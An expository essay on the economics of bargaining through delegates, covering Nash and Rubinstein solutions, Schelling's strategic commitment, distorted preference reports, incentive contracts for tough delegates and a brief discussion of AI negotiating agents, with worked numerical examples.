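# Bargaining Through Agents: Strategic Delegation and Distorted Preferences, from Human Representatives to AI Models

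## What it means for a delegate to distort a bargain

When a principal bargains through a delegate, the delegate settles the terms of a deal on the principal's behalf. Litigants send lawyers, house sellers send brokers and governments send diplomats. The delegate can now also be software. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) discusses AI agents that search, negotiate and transact for human principals. With either a human or a software delegate, one can ask whether, how and why the deal differs from the one the principals would have struck through direct bargaining.

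### The bargaining problem

Two parties have something to bargain about when both would gain from a deal but want different terms. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, gives the example of a house whose owner would sell for £50,000 or more and a buyer who would pay up to £70,000. These figures are their reservation values, the worst terms each would accept. The £20,000 difference is the surplus, the total gain from a deal. The disagreement point is what each party is left with if the talks fail.

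In the smaller sale used as the example from here on, a seller values an item at 40 and a buyer values it at 100, so the surplus is 60. Any price between 40 and 100 leaves both better off and determines how they divide the 60. An even split means a price of 70 and a gain of 30 each. If a second buyer had already offered the seller 50, her disagreement point would rise from 40 to 50 and she would refuse anything lower. The surplus from dealing with the first buyer would then shrink to 50, and an even split would put the price at 75.

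In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) set out conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet, without modelling the haggling. No other available deal should make both parties better off. Parties in symmetrical positions should do equally well. Removing options that the parties would not have chosen should not change the agreement. Nash proved that these conditions, together with the usual way of measuring utility, leave exactly one rule: measure each party's gain from the disagreement point, and pick the deal that maximizes the product of the two gains. In the example, the product at a price *p* is (*p* − 40)(100 − *p*), which is 800 at a price of 60, 900 at 70 and 800 again at 80, so the Nash solution is 70. When the parties can pay each other in money, and value it in proportion to the amount, the rule gives them equal money profits. Without money, the result can look lopsided. In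 Nash's barter example, two men swap small possessions such as a book, a bat and a pen, and one gains 12 on his scale while the other gains 5 on his. Nash also assumed that the two parties were equally skilled and knew each other's tastes completely, but people often hire a delegate because they doubt that the two sides are equally skilled.

In the ultimatum game, one party proposes a split and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would take any positive amount, so a seller making the proposal could ask for 99 and get it. But Falk's *Experimental and behavioral economics* reports that in an early experiment, run by Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze in 1982, proposers offered 37% of the money on average, and the most common offer was half. A week later, with experienced players, the average offer fell to 32% and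 responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen later pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40%, with 16% of offers rejected. A seller who offered the buyer 40% of the surplus in the example would ask for 76.

Most haggling has more than one round, as in Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers. The parties take turns proposing, and each refusal causes a delay that shrinks the value of any eventual deal to a fraction δ of what it was. Suppose whoever is proposing can secure a share *x*. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer next round, which is worth δ*x* today, so the current proposer has to offer δ*x* and keeps the rest. Setting *x* = 1 − δ*x* gives the first proposer a share of 1/(1 + δ), and agreement is immediate. With δ at 0.9, a seller who proposes first gets 31.6 of the 60 and the price is 71.6. With δ at 0.99,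 the price is about 70.2. Yildiz notes in *Nash meets Rubinstein in final-offer arbitration* that the Nash and Rubinstein solutions are close when δ is near 1. If one side is more impatient than the other, though, it gets a smaller share. In Muthoo's house sale, a desperate buyer facing a very patient owner pays £69,000.

### Three things a delegate can change

Mediated and direct bargaining can differ in efficiency, which is the share of the available surplus that the parties actually realise, and in division, which is how they split the surplus. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, distinguished the "efficiency" side of bargaining, where the parties look for adjustments that profit both, from the "distributional" side, where more for one means less for the other. Muthoo draws much the same line, and counts both failed agreements and costly delays as losses of efficiency.

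When a delegate does the bargaining, fidelity also matters. Fidelity is how closely the delegate's conduct and the terms it agrees to match what the principal wanted. A person bargaining for herself can make mistakes, but she has no instructions to depart from.

Each of these can change while the others stay the same. In the cases below, the seller uses a delegate and the buyer negotiates for himself.

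| Case | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Surplus realised | Seller's wishes followed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct bargaining | 70 | 30 | 30 | 60 | – |
| Delegate wins a better price | 85 | 45 | 15 | 60 | Yes |
| One sale in three falls through | 70 if they agree | 20 on average | 20 on average | 40 on average | Yes |
| Delegate invents a rival offer | 70 | 30 | 30 | 60 | No |

In the second case, the delegate does what the seller asked and does it well, so only the division of the gains changes. In the third, the delegate again asks for exactly what she wants, but messages go back and forth for so long that one buyer in three gives up. The parties still split the realised gains equally, but those gains are smaller. In the last case, the delegate makes up a competing bid even though the seller had told it not to bluff. The buyer pays the 70 he would have paid anyway, so the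 price alone doesn't reveal the problem.

Treating fidelity separately from efficiency keeps it from being left out of the analysis. In principle, one could count it as part of efficiency by putting a money value on the seller's dislike of the lie and subtracting that from the surplus. But nobody observes that value, and the data on a negotiation usually consist of a price or a failure to agree.

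Representing a principal faithfully also gets harder as the deal gets more complicated. Shahidi and colleagues note that someone selling a home mostly needs an agent who understands how she trades off price against speed, whereas a buyer's agent has to know many tastes, some of which the buyer has never put into words. They write that an AI agent may get a principal's preferences wrong because the principal cannot state them fully or consistently, or because the agent misreads what the principal did state. Better models should reduce misreading, but they help less when a principal cannot say what she wants, a difficulty that a human broker would also face.

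In practice a single change in behaviour often moves several outcomes together. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, has a simple model that makes this easy to see. Each side picks a level of toughness. A side's share of the surplus is its toughness divided by the total, and the chance that the talks collapse is the total divided by 12. The only equilibrium has both sides at 3: they split evenly when they agree, but half of all negotiations fail, so in the running example each side expects 15 instead of 30. (The failure rate depends on the formula. If breakdown responds more sharply to toughness, Rasmusen's model can push it as close to zero as one likes.)

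If the seller's delegate goes up to 4 while the buyer stays at 3, the seller's share of any completed deal rises from 50% to 57%, but the chance of a deal drops from 50% to about 42%. Her expected gain falls to 14.3 and the buyer's to 10.7. Someone who looked only at the prices of completed sales would miss these losses and think the delegate was an improvement.

### Where the distortion comes from

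Preference distortion is a gap between the preferences a delegate acts on and those its principal holds. The gap can have quite different origins.

Sometimes a principal wants a delegate whose incentives differ from their own. In Schelling's example of car insurance, an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private citizen settling out of court, because the company has a reputation to protect in later cases. That difference in incentives helps the driver. Economists call the deliberate use of such a delegate strategic delegation.

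A gap can also come from the delegate's own interests. An agency cost is what a principal loses because the delegate has interests or information of its own. Lawyers are the standard example. According to *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation*, an experimental study of litigation, the dominant view is that they prolong and escalate disputes in ways that enrich the profession and leave clients no better off. Whether lawyers behave this way is an empirical question, and the study's title raises the possibility that they help the parties cooperate instead.

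An AI model's training is a further source of distortion. Shahidi and colleagues observe that when a user's instructions are incomplete, a model fills the gaps with assumptions based on its training. They count this as a strength, and often it is. A model that knows a user dislikes recording audio can reasonably guess that she would dislike recording video too. But in a hypothetical sale, a seller types "get me a good price" and doesn't say how long to hold out. If training has left the model inclined to be accommodating, it may close at 60 when she would have held out for 70. Nobody in the bargain chose that inclination, and the model earns no commission from the quick sale.

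The same price of 60 could have come about in other ways. The seller might have deliberately picked a mild-mannered delegate to be sure of a sale, or a broker might have wanted his commission this week. An observer who sees only the price can't distinguish these cases from that of the accommodating model, yet each calls for a different remedy. A seller who regrets her choice can appoint someone else, and a broker in a hurry may respond to a different pay scheme. With the model, she can try fuller instructions, which help only to the extent that the model follows them.

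Real arrangements also mix the causes. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* analyses a seller who gives her intermediary a minimum price and pays him a commission on anything he gets above it. The commission motivates him to work for her, and the minimum price can give her a strategic advantage over the buyer. One contract can therefore both correct for the delegate's interests and deliberately distort his behaviour, and an observer who sees him turn down a low offer may not know which part of the contract caused the refusal.

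### Compared with what?

Calling a bargain distorted implies a comparison with an undistorted one. This baseline could be the theoretical optimum, in which every deal worth making goes through and the parties realise all 60, or the outcome the same principals would have reached by themselves.

The two can be far apart, because direct bargaining is quite wasteful too. Freyberger and Larsen (2024) estimated from offers and counteroffers on eBay that, for the median product, 37% of negotiations end in impasse even when the buyer values the good more than the seller does. VoxEU's *The losses from failed negotiations* estimates that, for used cars sold through auction houses, 17–24% of negotiations fail although a worthwhile deal exists, and that the lost surplus is 12–23% of what was available. One reason is private information. Neither side knows the other's reservation value, and, as Muthoo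 explains, a costly delay can be the only credible way for a party to show that it won't concede more.

Suppose the seller and buyer in the running example would reach agreement 63% of the time on their own, roughly the eBay rate, for an expected surplus of 37.8. If their delegates agree 70% of the time, the expected surplus is 42. The delegates add 4.2 over direct bargaining, which is the relevant comparison for a principal deciding whether to use one. The expected surplus is still 18 below the optimum. That gap measures how much room for improvement is left under any arrangement, which is useful to someone designing a marketplace, but it can't show that delegates caused the loss.

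Theoretical predictions about division mislead in a similar way. In *Strategic delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) found that proposers in an ultimatum experiment got a larger share when they used a delegate. This effect appears only when the results are compared with how people actually play, because in theory a proposer already takes almost everything.

The choice of benchmark also affects how much we should blame delegates for failed deals in general. In *Bargaining through agents*, Schotter et al. (2000) try to explain why face-to-face bargaining is extremely efficient in the laboratory but often seems to break down outside it. They attribute the difference to agents, and their experiment found substantially more inefficiency when agents bargained than when principals did. Comparing agents with principals is the right test, and the result is good evidence that delegation can destroy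 value. But agents seem to be an incomplete explanation of why deals fail in general, since many people on eBay presumably haggle for themselves and still fail to agree more than a third of the time. The two findings don't flatly contradict each other, though, because eBay bargaining is not face to face.

Some bargains have no direct version to compare with. Shahidi and colleagues expect cheap AI agents to take on many tasks that people would otherwise not have attempted. If the seller in the example would never have looked for a buyer, her direct outcome is the disagreement point, a gain of zero. A delegate that sells for 45 then leaves her better off by 5, even though the buyer gets the other 55 of the 60.

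## Choosing a delegate who wants something different

A seller who values her item at 40 would rather sell for 45 than not sell, so a buyer who knows this can hold out for 45. If she sends a delegate who would refuse 45, the buyer has to offer more. Schelling built the theory of strategic delegation on this observation. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled getting the idea in graduate school from reviews of the founding book of game theory, then seeing it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. His 1956 essay became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

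### Why a stubborn delegate gets more

With the seller as the party who delegates, the argument has these steps:

1. Many prices would leave both parties better off than no deal, and each party would accept any of them if the only alternative were failure.
2. A party therefore concedes only when she believes that the other side won't.
3. The seller can't create that belief just by announcing a high minimum, because the buyer knows that she would back down.
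4. A delegate can be unable to back down, because nobody can change his instructions in time, or unwilling, because his interests differ from hers.
5. The buyer sees and understands this before he has tied his own hands.
6. A buyer who can have either the delegate's price or nothing takes the price.

If all of this holds, the price ends up close to the most that the buyer would pay.

Schelling illustrated the problem of belief with a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to convince the seller that he will pay only $16,000. Schelling advised the buyer to "make it true". The buyer could sign an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $16,001 would then cost him $21,001 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. He would have a reason to refuse, and he could prove it by showing the seller the bet.

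A delegate can bind a bargainer as the bet does. In one of Schelling's examples, a board of directors authorises an agent to pay at most $16,000, and the board can't meet again for several months. Even if the agent thinks $17,000 is a fair price, he can't pay it. Union officials can also put themselves in this position by persuading their members, before wage talks, that any negotiator who comes back with much less than $2 an hour is incompetent. If they then accept $1.60, they may lose their jobs, and the management knows it.

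The buyer may not give in at the last step. Schelling made an exception for an opponent so enraged that he refuses out of spite, and the rejected offers in the ultimatum experiments suggest that this exception isn't rare. It also matters a great deal whether the buyer can see the commitment, since Schelling considered a commitment that the other side can't see a needless loss of flexibility.

*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives a small example of who gains from delegation. A proposer can offer a responder either $1 or $5 out of $6. A responder who plays for herself will accept $1, so the proposer offers $1. Suppose she instead hires a delegate who is paid only if he rejects $1 or accepts $5. A proposer who has read that contract offers $5. The responder receives $4 more than before, so the delegate is worth hiring if he costs less than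 that. The proposer has no use for a delegate here, because in theory he already gets the best available outcome by himself.

In the 1980s Vickers, Sklivas, and Fershtman and Judd formalised the idea for firms that choose their managers' incentives. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) considers owners who care only about profit but can pay their managers for a mix of profit and sales. When firms compete by choosing how much to produce, a manager paid partly for sales will produce more than one paid only for profit. A rival manager who knows about the pay scheme will produce less to avoid flooding the market, so the owner can make more profit by hiring a manager who doesn't pursue profit alone.

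### One side delegates

Suppose the sale price is the midpoint between the reservation values that the two negotiators act on. This is the Nash solution again, and it gives a price of 70 when the buyer and seller bargain directly.

If the seller sends a delegate who acts as if the item were worth 90, the price becomes 95, the midpoint of 90 and 100. The seller's gain rises from 30 to 55, and the buyer's falls to 5. The sale still goes through, so the total surplus is still 60.

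The delegate needs no special skill for this. He sees a surplus of only 10 and gets half of it. The seller gains that 5 plus the 50 difference between her true value and the delegate's, which is never negotiated.

More generally, a delegate who acts on a value of *s* gets a price of (*s* + 100)/2, and the seller gains *s*/2 + 10. Making the delegate one unit tougher raises her gain by half a unit, until *s* reaches 100 and she takes the entire surplus. At 101, there is no price both negotiators would accept, so her gain drops from 60 to zero.

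The best delegate's minimum price is thus right at the buyer's limit, so the seller has to know what that limit is. If it is 85, a delegate who holds out for 90 loses a sale that the seller could have made herself at 62.5. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* finds the same danger when a seller binds her intermediary to a minimum price, because the minimum may exceed what some buyers would pay.

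### Both sides delegate

The buyer can respond to the delegate who wants 90 by appointing someone who will pay at most 90. The price then falls from 95 to 90, which raises the buyer's gain from 5 to 10. The table gives the outcomes for a few other pairings, with gains measured by the principals' true values.

| | Buyer's delegate pays up to 100 | Buyer's delegate pays up to 70 | Buyer's delegate pays up to 50 |
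|---|---|---|---|
| **Seller's delegate accepts 40 or more** | Price 70; seller gains 30, buyer 30 | Price 55; seller gains 15, buyer 45 | Price 45; seller gains 5, buyer 55 |
| **Seller's delegate accepts 70 or more** | Price 85; seller gains 45, buyer 15 | Price 70; seller gains 30, buyer 30 | No deal |
| **Seller's delegate accepts 90 or more** | Price 95; seller gains 55, buyer 5 | No deal | No deal |

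If the buyer's delegate will pay up to *b*, the seller's gain is (*s* + *b*)/2 − 40. This gain grows with *s* until *s* equals *b*, and falls to zero once *s* exceeds *b*. So if *b* is above 40, she does best by setting *s* equal to *b*. Likewise, if *s* is below 100, the buyer does best by setting *b* equal to *s*.

An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither side would want to change alone, so any pair of matching values from 40 to 100 qualifies. The delegates trade at the value they share, such as 55 or 90. Having no trade can also be an equilibrium. Suppose the seller's delegate insists on at least 100 and the buyer's will pay at most 40. If only one side changed its delegate, the buyer could get the item only by paying 100 or more, or the seller could sell only at 40 or less, so neither would gain by changing.

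The principals' true values determine the price in direct bargaining, but only limit the range of possible prices once both sides delegate. If the seller's true value were 50 instead of 40, direct bargaining would give a price of 75 instead of 70, but two delegates with values of 90 would still trade at 90.

The result predicts almost nothing. It rules out prices at which a principal would lose money and hardly anything else, so we can't use it to predict whether delegation favours buyers or sellers, or even whether they will trade. Schelling started from the observation that haggling could end at any price in the range. That indeterminacy remains under delegation here, but the principals now face it when they appoint their delegates.

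Something else has to settle the outcome, and timing could. If the seller visibly appoints first, she can choose a delegate at 99, and the buyer's best reply is to match him and gain 1. This fits Schelling's remark that in a world of freely available, absolute commitments, the first firm offer wins. If both sides appoint at the same time, they may end up with delegates who can't agree on anything.

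A richer model can also narrow the range. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023), a party's power to commit comes from the cost of conceding and depends on what the two sides demand. When conceding becomes extremely costly, the only remaining outcome is the Kalai solution, which keeps the two parties' gains in a fixed ratio. With a ratio of one to one, the price in the example would again be 70.

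### False reports about risk

The delegates discussed so far have different reservation values from their principals. If they differ only in how much they mind risk, the theory gives a much more precise answer. The classic result, in Crawford and Varian's *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (1979), concerns false reports of preferences.

Two people are dividing a fixed amount of a single good. Each reports a utility function, and the Nash solution divides the good as if the reports were true. Each reported function has to be increasing, so that more is better, and concave, so that each extra unit adds no more utility than the one before. A concave function describes someone who is averse or indifferent to risk. The two people can't lie about what they would have without a deal.

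The Nash solution usually gives a risk-averse party less. Suppose the surplus is still 60, the seller's utility equals her money gain, and the buyer's utility is the square root of his. If the seller gets *x*, the solution maximizes *x*√(60 − *x*), which gives *x* = 40. The price is 80, so the buyer gains 20 instead of 30. His position is weak because an extra unit of money adds little to his utility compared with what he would lose if the talks collapsed.

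The buyer gets back to 30 by claiming to be indifferent to risk, which is the best he can do against a seller who makes the same claim. At the Nash solution, the ratio of *u*′(*x*), the utility of a little more, to *u*(*x*), the utility of the whole share, is the same for both parties, and whoever reports a higher ratio gets a larger share. The ratio can't exceed 1/*x* for a concave function that starts at zero. A straight line reaches that limit at every *x*, so it is the best report whatever the other party says. Both parties therefore report straight lines and divide the good equally.

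The restriction to concave reports is essential. If the arbitrator considered only definite splits of the money, a party who could claim to love risk, with a utility of *x*², would get 40 against an opponent with a straight-line utility. The opponent would then want to exaggerate too. Risk aversion is usually a handicap, but it can help when the agreement is itself a gamble that could leave a party worse off than no deal, because a cautious party may need better terms before he accepts.

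When the parties can misstate only their attitude to risk, the only predicted outcome is an equal split, but almost any price is possible when they can misstate their reservation values. Crawford and Varian's result therefore depends heavily on assuming that everyone knows what the parties would have without a deal. In a house sale, this is usually what each side most wants to find out about the other.

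Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, extended the analysis to several goods, where people can also lie about which goods they prefer. He found that, for a class of bargaining rules that includes the Nash solution, any "equal-income competitive" allocation is an equilibrium of the reporting game, subject to a technical constraint. Such an allocation results when both people have the same budget and buy what they truly want at prices that clear the market.

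Suppose Ann and Ben inherit ten chairs and ten lamps. Ann values a chair at 3 and a lamp at 1, and Ben has the opposite tastes. With equal budgets and equal prices, Ann buys all the chairs and Ben all the lamps. They can reach the same allocation if both falsely claim to value chairs and lamps equally. The Nash solution then gives each of them ten items but doesn't determine which ones, so a tie-breaking rule is needed, and Sobel makes such rules part of the game. Suppose the rule gives Ann the chairs. Whatever she reports instead, the Nash solution leaves Ben with at least half of his reported total, which is ten items. Ann can therefore get at most ten items, and she already has the ten she values most, so she has no reason to change her report.

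Both reports are false, and the outcome is still efficient and suits them both. But Sobel's theorem doesn't guarantee that they would reach it. With several goods, no single report is best against whatever the other person might report, so each has to guess.

### Lying compared with delegating

Mathematically, a false report is the same as a delegate whose preferences differ from the principal's, because in both cases the rule that picks the deal doesn't use the principal's true utility function. But a seller who tells an arbitrator that her item is worth 90 to her still values it at 40. If her claim prevents a sale, she will be tempted to go back to the buyer and accept 80. An arbitrator who mechanically applies a formula won't take this into account, but a buyer negotiating with her directly might refuse her price because he expects her to give in.

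A delegate who really wants 90 will turn down 80, so the buyer can't succeed by calling his bluff. This is his advantage over a seller who only claims to want 90, but it can be a drawback when circumstances change. Suppose the buyer unexpectedly adds to an offer of 80 a week in a holiday home that the seller would love. A seller who had only exaggerated could accept. Her delegate may refuse, because he is acting on a value of 90 and has no interest in the holiday.

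Delegating also gives a person fewer options than lying, because she can report any utility function she can write down, but to delegate she has to find somebody with suitable preferences or pay somebody to act as if he had them. Crawford and Varian's theorem would apply to delegates only if each side could find one who is indifferent to risk and the other side could recognise him as such.

### Paying a delegate to be tough

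A seller who can't find a delegate with the right tastes may be able to create the same incentives with a contract. Kirstein (2009), in *Optimal Delegation in Nash Bargaining*, considers a principal who can't give her delegate a binding minimum price. She pays him a share of the gain if he reaches a deal and, more surprisingly, a bonus if he fails.

Suppose the seller promises her delegate 10% of her gain from a sale, or 5 if there is no sale. At a price of 90 her gain is 50 and his share is 5, the same as he would get without a sale. He therefore bargains as if the item were worth 90 to him, and the price is 95. Because the item sells, she doesn't have to pay the 5 promised for no sale. He earns 5.5 and she keeps 49.5, compared with 30 if she had bargained for herself.

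If she raises the bonus to 6, the delegate needs a price of 100 to break even. She gains the full 60 and keeps 54 after paying him. A bonus above 6 would make him prefer failure. A smaller share and a smaller bonus could make him just as tough and leave more for her, but he won't take the job for less than he could earn elsewhere. If he could earn 6 elsewhere, the best contract is a 10% share and a bonus of 6. Hiring him is worthwhile only if he could earn less than 30 elsewhere, because 30 is the half of the surplus that the buyer would otherwise have kept.

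*Strategic delegation in Nash bargaining* (Kirstein, 2024), a later version, again finds that the optimal contract combines a small share with a high reward for failure, and that it doesn't depend on the delegate's bargaining skill. Standard advice on paying agents, by contrast, is to give a risk-neutral agent a large share so that he works hard. The two recommendations address different problems, since Kirstein's 2009 model leaves out effort.

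Kirstein also suggests that the model helps explain why estate agents work for a commission of around 6%, which gives them only $600 for raising a price from $420,000 to $430,000. That seems doubtful even within the model, because estate agents don't normally get a bonus when a sale falls through, and without one the size of the delegate's share doesn't affect the price. Agents on 6% and 60% would settle at the same midpoint, so a low commission saves the seller money but doesn't make her agent bargain harder.

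The optimal contract also looks fragile. It leaves the delegate and the buyer with nothing to gain from agreeing, so a small error about the buyer's limit would be enough to prevent the sale. Kirstein avoids this problem by assuming that everyone has complete information.

### Narrowing the range when both delegate

Kirstein's contracts are for one side only. In *Have your lawyer call my lawyer*, Jones (1989) lets both parties choose their negotiators at the same time, knowing what deal each pair would reach. A leading case has only one equilibrium, and in it neither party picks the most extreme delegate available. Unless the parties have identical tastes, each sends someone whose tastes differ from their own. Compared with representing themselves, one party may gain at the other's expense, but often both lose.

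This result is more definite and more pessimistic than that of the midpoint game, where two matching delegates shift money from one principal to the other without wasting any. Schelling's argument alone doesn't settle whether strategic delegation is wasteful, because it focuses on why a party would want a stubborn delegate, with much less on what happens when both parties choose one.

Imperfect communication can also reduce the number of equilibria. In *Bargaining with Noisy Delegation* (Burtraw, 1993), principals instruct their delegates under the Nash solution, but the instructions are communicated imprecisely. Burtraw found a unique equilibrium numerically. The delegates sometimes fail to agree, and the dispute then goes to a fallback such as arbitration. As this imprecision shrinks to zero, the equilibrium approaches one of the many that exist when principals instruct their delegates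 perfectly. Risk aversion remains a disadvantage, though a smaller one than in the standard Nash solution.

The midpoint game shows why noise has this effect. Suppose each delegate mishears his limit by a random amount, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. If the principals gave matching limits, half of all sales would fail. Each side therefore asks for a little less, giving up some of the price to lower the risk of failure. In the only equilibrium, the seller names about 64 and the buyer about 76. The average price is 70, and about 94% of sales go through. With a standard deviation of 1, the limits are about 68 and 72, and 99% of sales go through.

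A price of 90 is no longer an equilibrium, because at 90 the buyer has only 10 to lose from a failed sale and the seller has 50. The buyer can push harder because he has less to lose, so the seller backs off until they have equal amounts at stake. A little uncertainty thus makes the theory more informative, but it also causes some deals to fail.

### Delegates who make cooperation easier

In all of these examples, the delegate is at least as demanding as the principal. Delegation can harden positions, but in models of competing firms it can also support cooperation.

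Consider two firms with a unit cost of 40, in a market where the price is 100 minus their total output. If both managers maximize profit, each firm produces 20 and earns 400. Under Fershtman and Judd's pay schemes, if only one owner rewards sales, she can get her manager to produce 30. The rival then cuts back to 15, and her firm earns 450 while the rival earns 225. But if both owners reward sales, each firm produces 24 and earns only 288. If the firms cooperated and produced 15 each, they would each earn 450.

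Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) proved in *Observable Contracts* that delegates can deliver this cooperative result. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no principal can be made better off without hurting another. If everyone knows the contracts the principals have signed, every Pareto optimal outcome can become the unique equilibrium of a game between delegates. The paper demonstrates this with a duopoly of this type.

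Much depends on which contracts are available. Fershtman and Judd allowed only a fixed mix of profit and sales. Imagine instead that each manager gets a bonus only if his own firm earns at least 450. If the other firm produces 15, he can earn the bonus by producing 15 too, and he gains nothing from producing more. An owner who switches to an aggressive manager puts the bonus out of the rival manager's reach, and he then has nothing to lose by flooding the market. That threat helps to keep both owners in line. (The uniqueness in the theorem needs more than this simple bonus, since two managers who have both missed their targets have no reason to change course.)

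The theorem is a strong objection to the view that delegation only hardens positions, but it requires contracts that everybody can see and nobody will secretly rewrite. It also defines efficiency only in terms of the principals' interests, and in the duopoly their cooperation raises the price that customers pay from 60 to 70. Fershtman and Judd noted that rewarding a manager for a competitor's profits might be illegal for this reason. Because *every* efficient outcome can be an equilibrium, the theorem leaves the division of the gains as open as the midpoint game does.

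Principals may also choose softer delegates without planning to cooperate. In Fershtman and Judd's model, when firms compete by setting prices for somewhat different products, each owner pays her manager to keep sales low. The manager charges more, and the rival's manager responds by raising his own price.

In politics, whether a reluctant or a keen delegate is better depends on the voting rule. *Strategic Delegation and Voting Rules* (Harstad, 2008) models districts that send representatives to decide on a public project. A reluctant representative can demand more compensation for approving the project, which is Schelling's effect. But a keen one needs less compensation, and so is more likely to be part of the winning majority that shares the gains. Districts therefore prefer reluctant representatives if the rules require a large majority, and keen ones if a small majority is enough. A sale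 between two people needs the consent of both, like a vote that must be unanimous, so a tough delegate is an advantage.

Even in a two-party negotiation, though, matching the other side's delegate can be a mistake. Mukherjee and Saha (2024), in *Bilateral Delegation, Wage Bargaining, and Innovation*, study a firm that invests in its workers' productivity before negotiating wages with a union. When both sides delegate, the firm invests more and its profit rises, but the union ends up worse off. The union does better to negotiate for itself and let only the firm delegate. The firm still invests more, and the workers share the benefit through higher wages.

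## When tough delegates destroy value

In the midpoint game, two delegates with matching limits always trade. But principals often have to choose from whoever is available, without knowing whom the other side will send, so their delegates' limits may not match.

### Tough and honest delegates

Suppose each side in the sale can send either an honest delegate or a tough one. An honest delegate acts on the principal's true value, which is 40 for the seller and 100 for the buyer. A tough delegate acts as if the item were worth 90 to the seller or 50 to the buyer. The two sides choose at the same time, and the price is again the midpoint between the delegates' values.

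| | Buyer's delegate is honest | Buyer's delegate is tough |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller's delegate is honest** | Price 70; seller gains 30, buyer 30 | Price 45; seller gains 5, buyer 55 |
| **Seller's delegate is tough** | Price 95; seller gains 55, buyer 5 | No deal; both gain 0 |

A tough delegate earns his principal 55 against an honest opponent, where an honest delegate would earn 30, but he earns nothing against a tough opponent, where an honest delegate would earn 5. There are therefore two equilibria in which only one side is tough. In one the seller gets 55 and the buyer 5, and in the other the payoffs are reversed. The item sells in both, so no value is lost. But each side prefers the equilibrium in which its own delegate is the tough one, and if both choose tough delegates, they get no deal.

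There is also an equilibrium in which both sides choose at random. If the buyer is tough with probability *q*, the seller expects 30(1 − *q*) + 5*q* from an honest delegate and 55(1 − *q*) from a tough one. These are equal when *q* is 5/6. By symmetry each side is tough with probability 5/6, so both are tough, and the talks fail, in 25 of 36 cases. Each side expects about 9.2, compared with 30 if both were honest. (Nobody has to roll a die. The probability can also describe how unsure each principal is about the other's choice.)

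The damage depends on how tough the available delegates are. If tough delegates for both seller and buyer acted on a value of 70, they would still trade at 70 when they met, and their toughness would cancel out. If the seller's delegate acted on 80 and the buyer's on 60, they could not agree. In the symmetric equilibrium, each side would then choose a tough delegate two-thirds of the time, four negotiations in nine would fail, and each side would expect to gain 16.7. So toughness in this game only moves money between the principals until the delegates' limits no longer overlap, after which it makes some negotiations fail.

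### Delegates who might back down

A tough delegate in this game never gives in. An earlier model by Ellingsen and Miettinen suggests that conflict could increase if he sometimes did. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) reports that, in that model, both sides may be unable to avoid making aggressive and incompatible commitments when commitments require little sacrifice and are irreversible, the parties can attempt them only before the talks, and the attempts sometimes fail.

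The running example shows why unreliable commitments can be a problem. Suppose a tough delegate loses his nerve one time in five and then behaves like an honest one. If the buyer sends a tough delegate, the seller expects 10 from sending an honest delegate and 10.8 from sending a tough one. A tough delegate is still the seller's better choice if the buyer sends an honest one, so both sides always send tough delegates. This eliminates the two equilibria in which the item always sold. The talks fail whenever both delegates hold firm, which is 64% of the time, and each side expects 10.8.

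This happens whenever tough delegates back down more than one time in six. If they demanded the entire surplus, even a tiny chance of backing down would be enough. A principal who sent an honest delegate would then gain nothing unless the other side's delegate backed down, and in that case she would have done better with a tough one.

Miettinen and Perea study commitments that last for only one round. In their model the parties take turns making offers, and before each round both can commit to a minimum share at a small cost that rises with the share. They suggest that this fits delegates who go back to their principals for new instructions whenever a round fails. The parties agree immediately. The proposer has no reason to commit, since she can offer whatever the responder has committed to. The responder knows this and demands the most that the proposer would concede to avoid waiting another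 round.

As the number of rounds grows and the cost of committing shrinks, the two sides swap the shares they would get in Rubinstein's model. With δ at 0.9, a seller who proposes first gets 28.4 of the 60 instead of 31.6. Short mandates still affect how much each side gets, but they remove the wasteful standoff.

People may also avoid standoffs better than the theory suggests. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment in which pairs divided 12 euros in an ultimatum game. In some sessions, both players could first bind themselves to a minimum, and they mostly chose about half. In the late rounds of those sessions, players lost almost no money, while those in the ordinary ultimatum game still lost a noticeable amount. This is encouraging, but the players bargained for themselves, their commitments always held, and they knew how much money they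 were splitting. A buyer and seller who don't know each other's limits have no obvious halfway point to settle on.

### Deals of the wrong size

When two people haggle over a single item, any price they agree on realises the whole surplus. But many negotiations also affect how much people produce, and in those a tough delegate can waste value even if the two sides reach a deal.

Mauleon and Vannetelbosch's *Strategic union delegation and strike activity*, for example, models wage bargaining between a firm and a union that cares about both wages and jobs. The union can send delegates who care only about wages, such as senior members whose own jobs are safe. After the talks, the firm decides how many workers to employ.

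Suppose the firm can sell its output at a price of 100 minus the quantity, each unit takes one unit of labour, and workers could earn 40 elsewhere. If the two sides are equally patient, the model gives these results:

| | Delegates care about wages and jobs | Delegates care only about wages |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | 55 | 60 |
| Employment | 22.5 | 20 |
| Union's gain | 337.5 | 400 |
| Firm's profit | 506.25 | 400 |
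| Combined gain | 843.75 | 800 |

The union does better with the tougher delegates, so it has good reason to send them. But the firm loses more than the union gains, and customers pay 80 instead of 77.5. These losses occur even though only one side has delegated strategically and nobody has walked out.

In Mauleon and Vannetelbosch's model, strikes can occur when neither side knows how patient the other is. The longest possible strike is then longer with delegates who care only about wages, but this upper limit can't be used to predict how long a typical strike would last.

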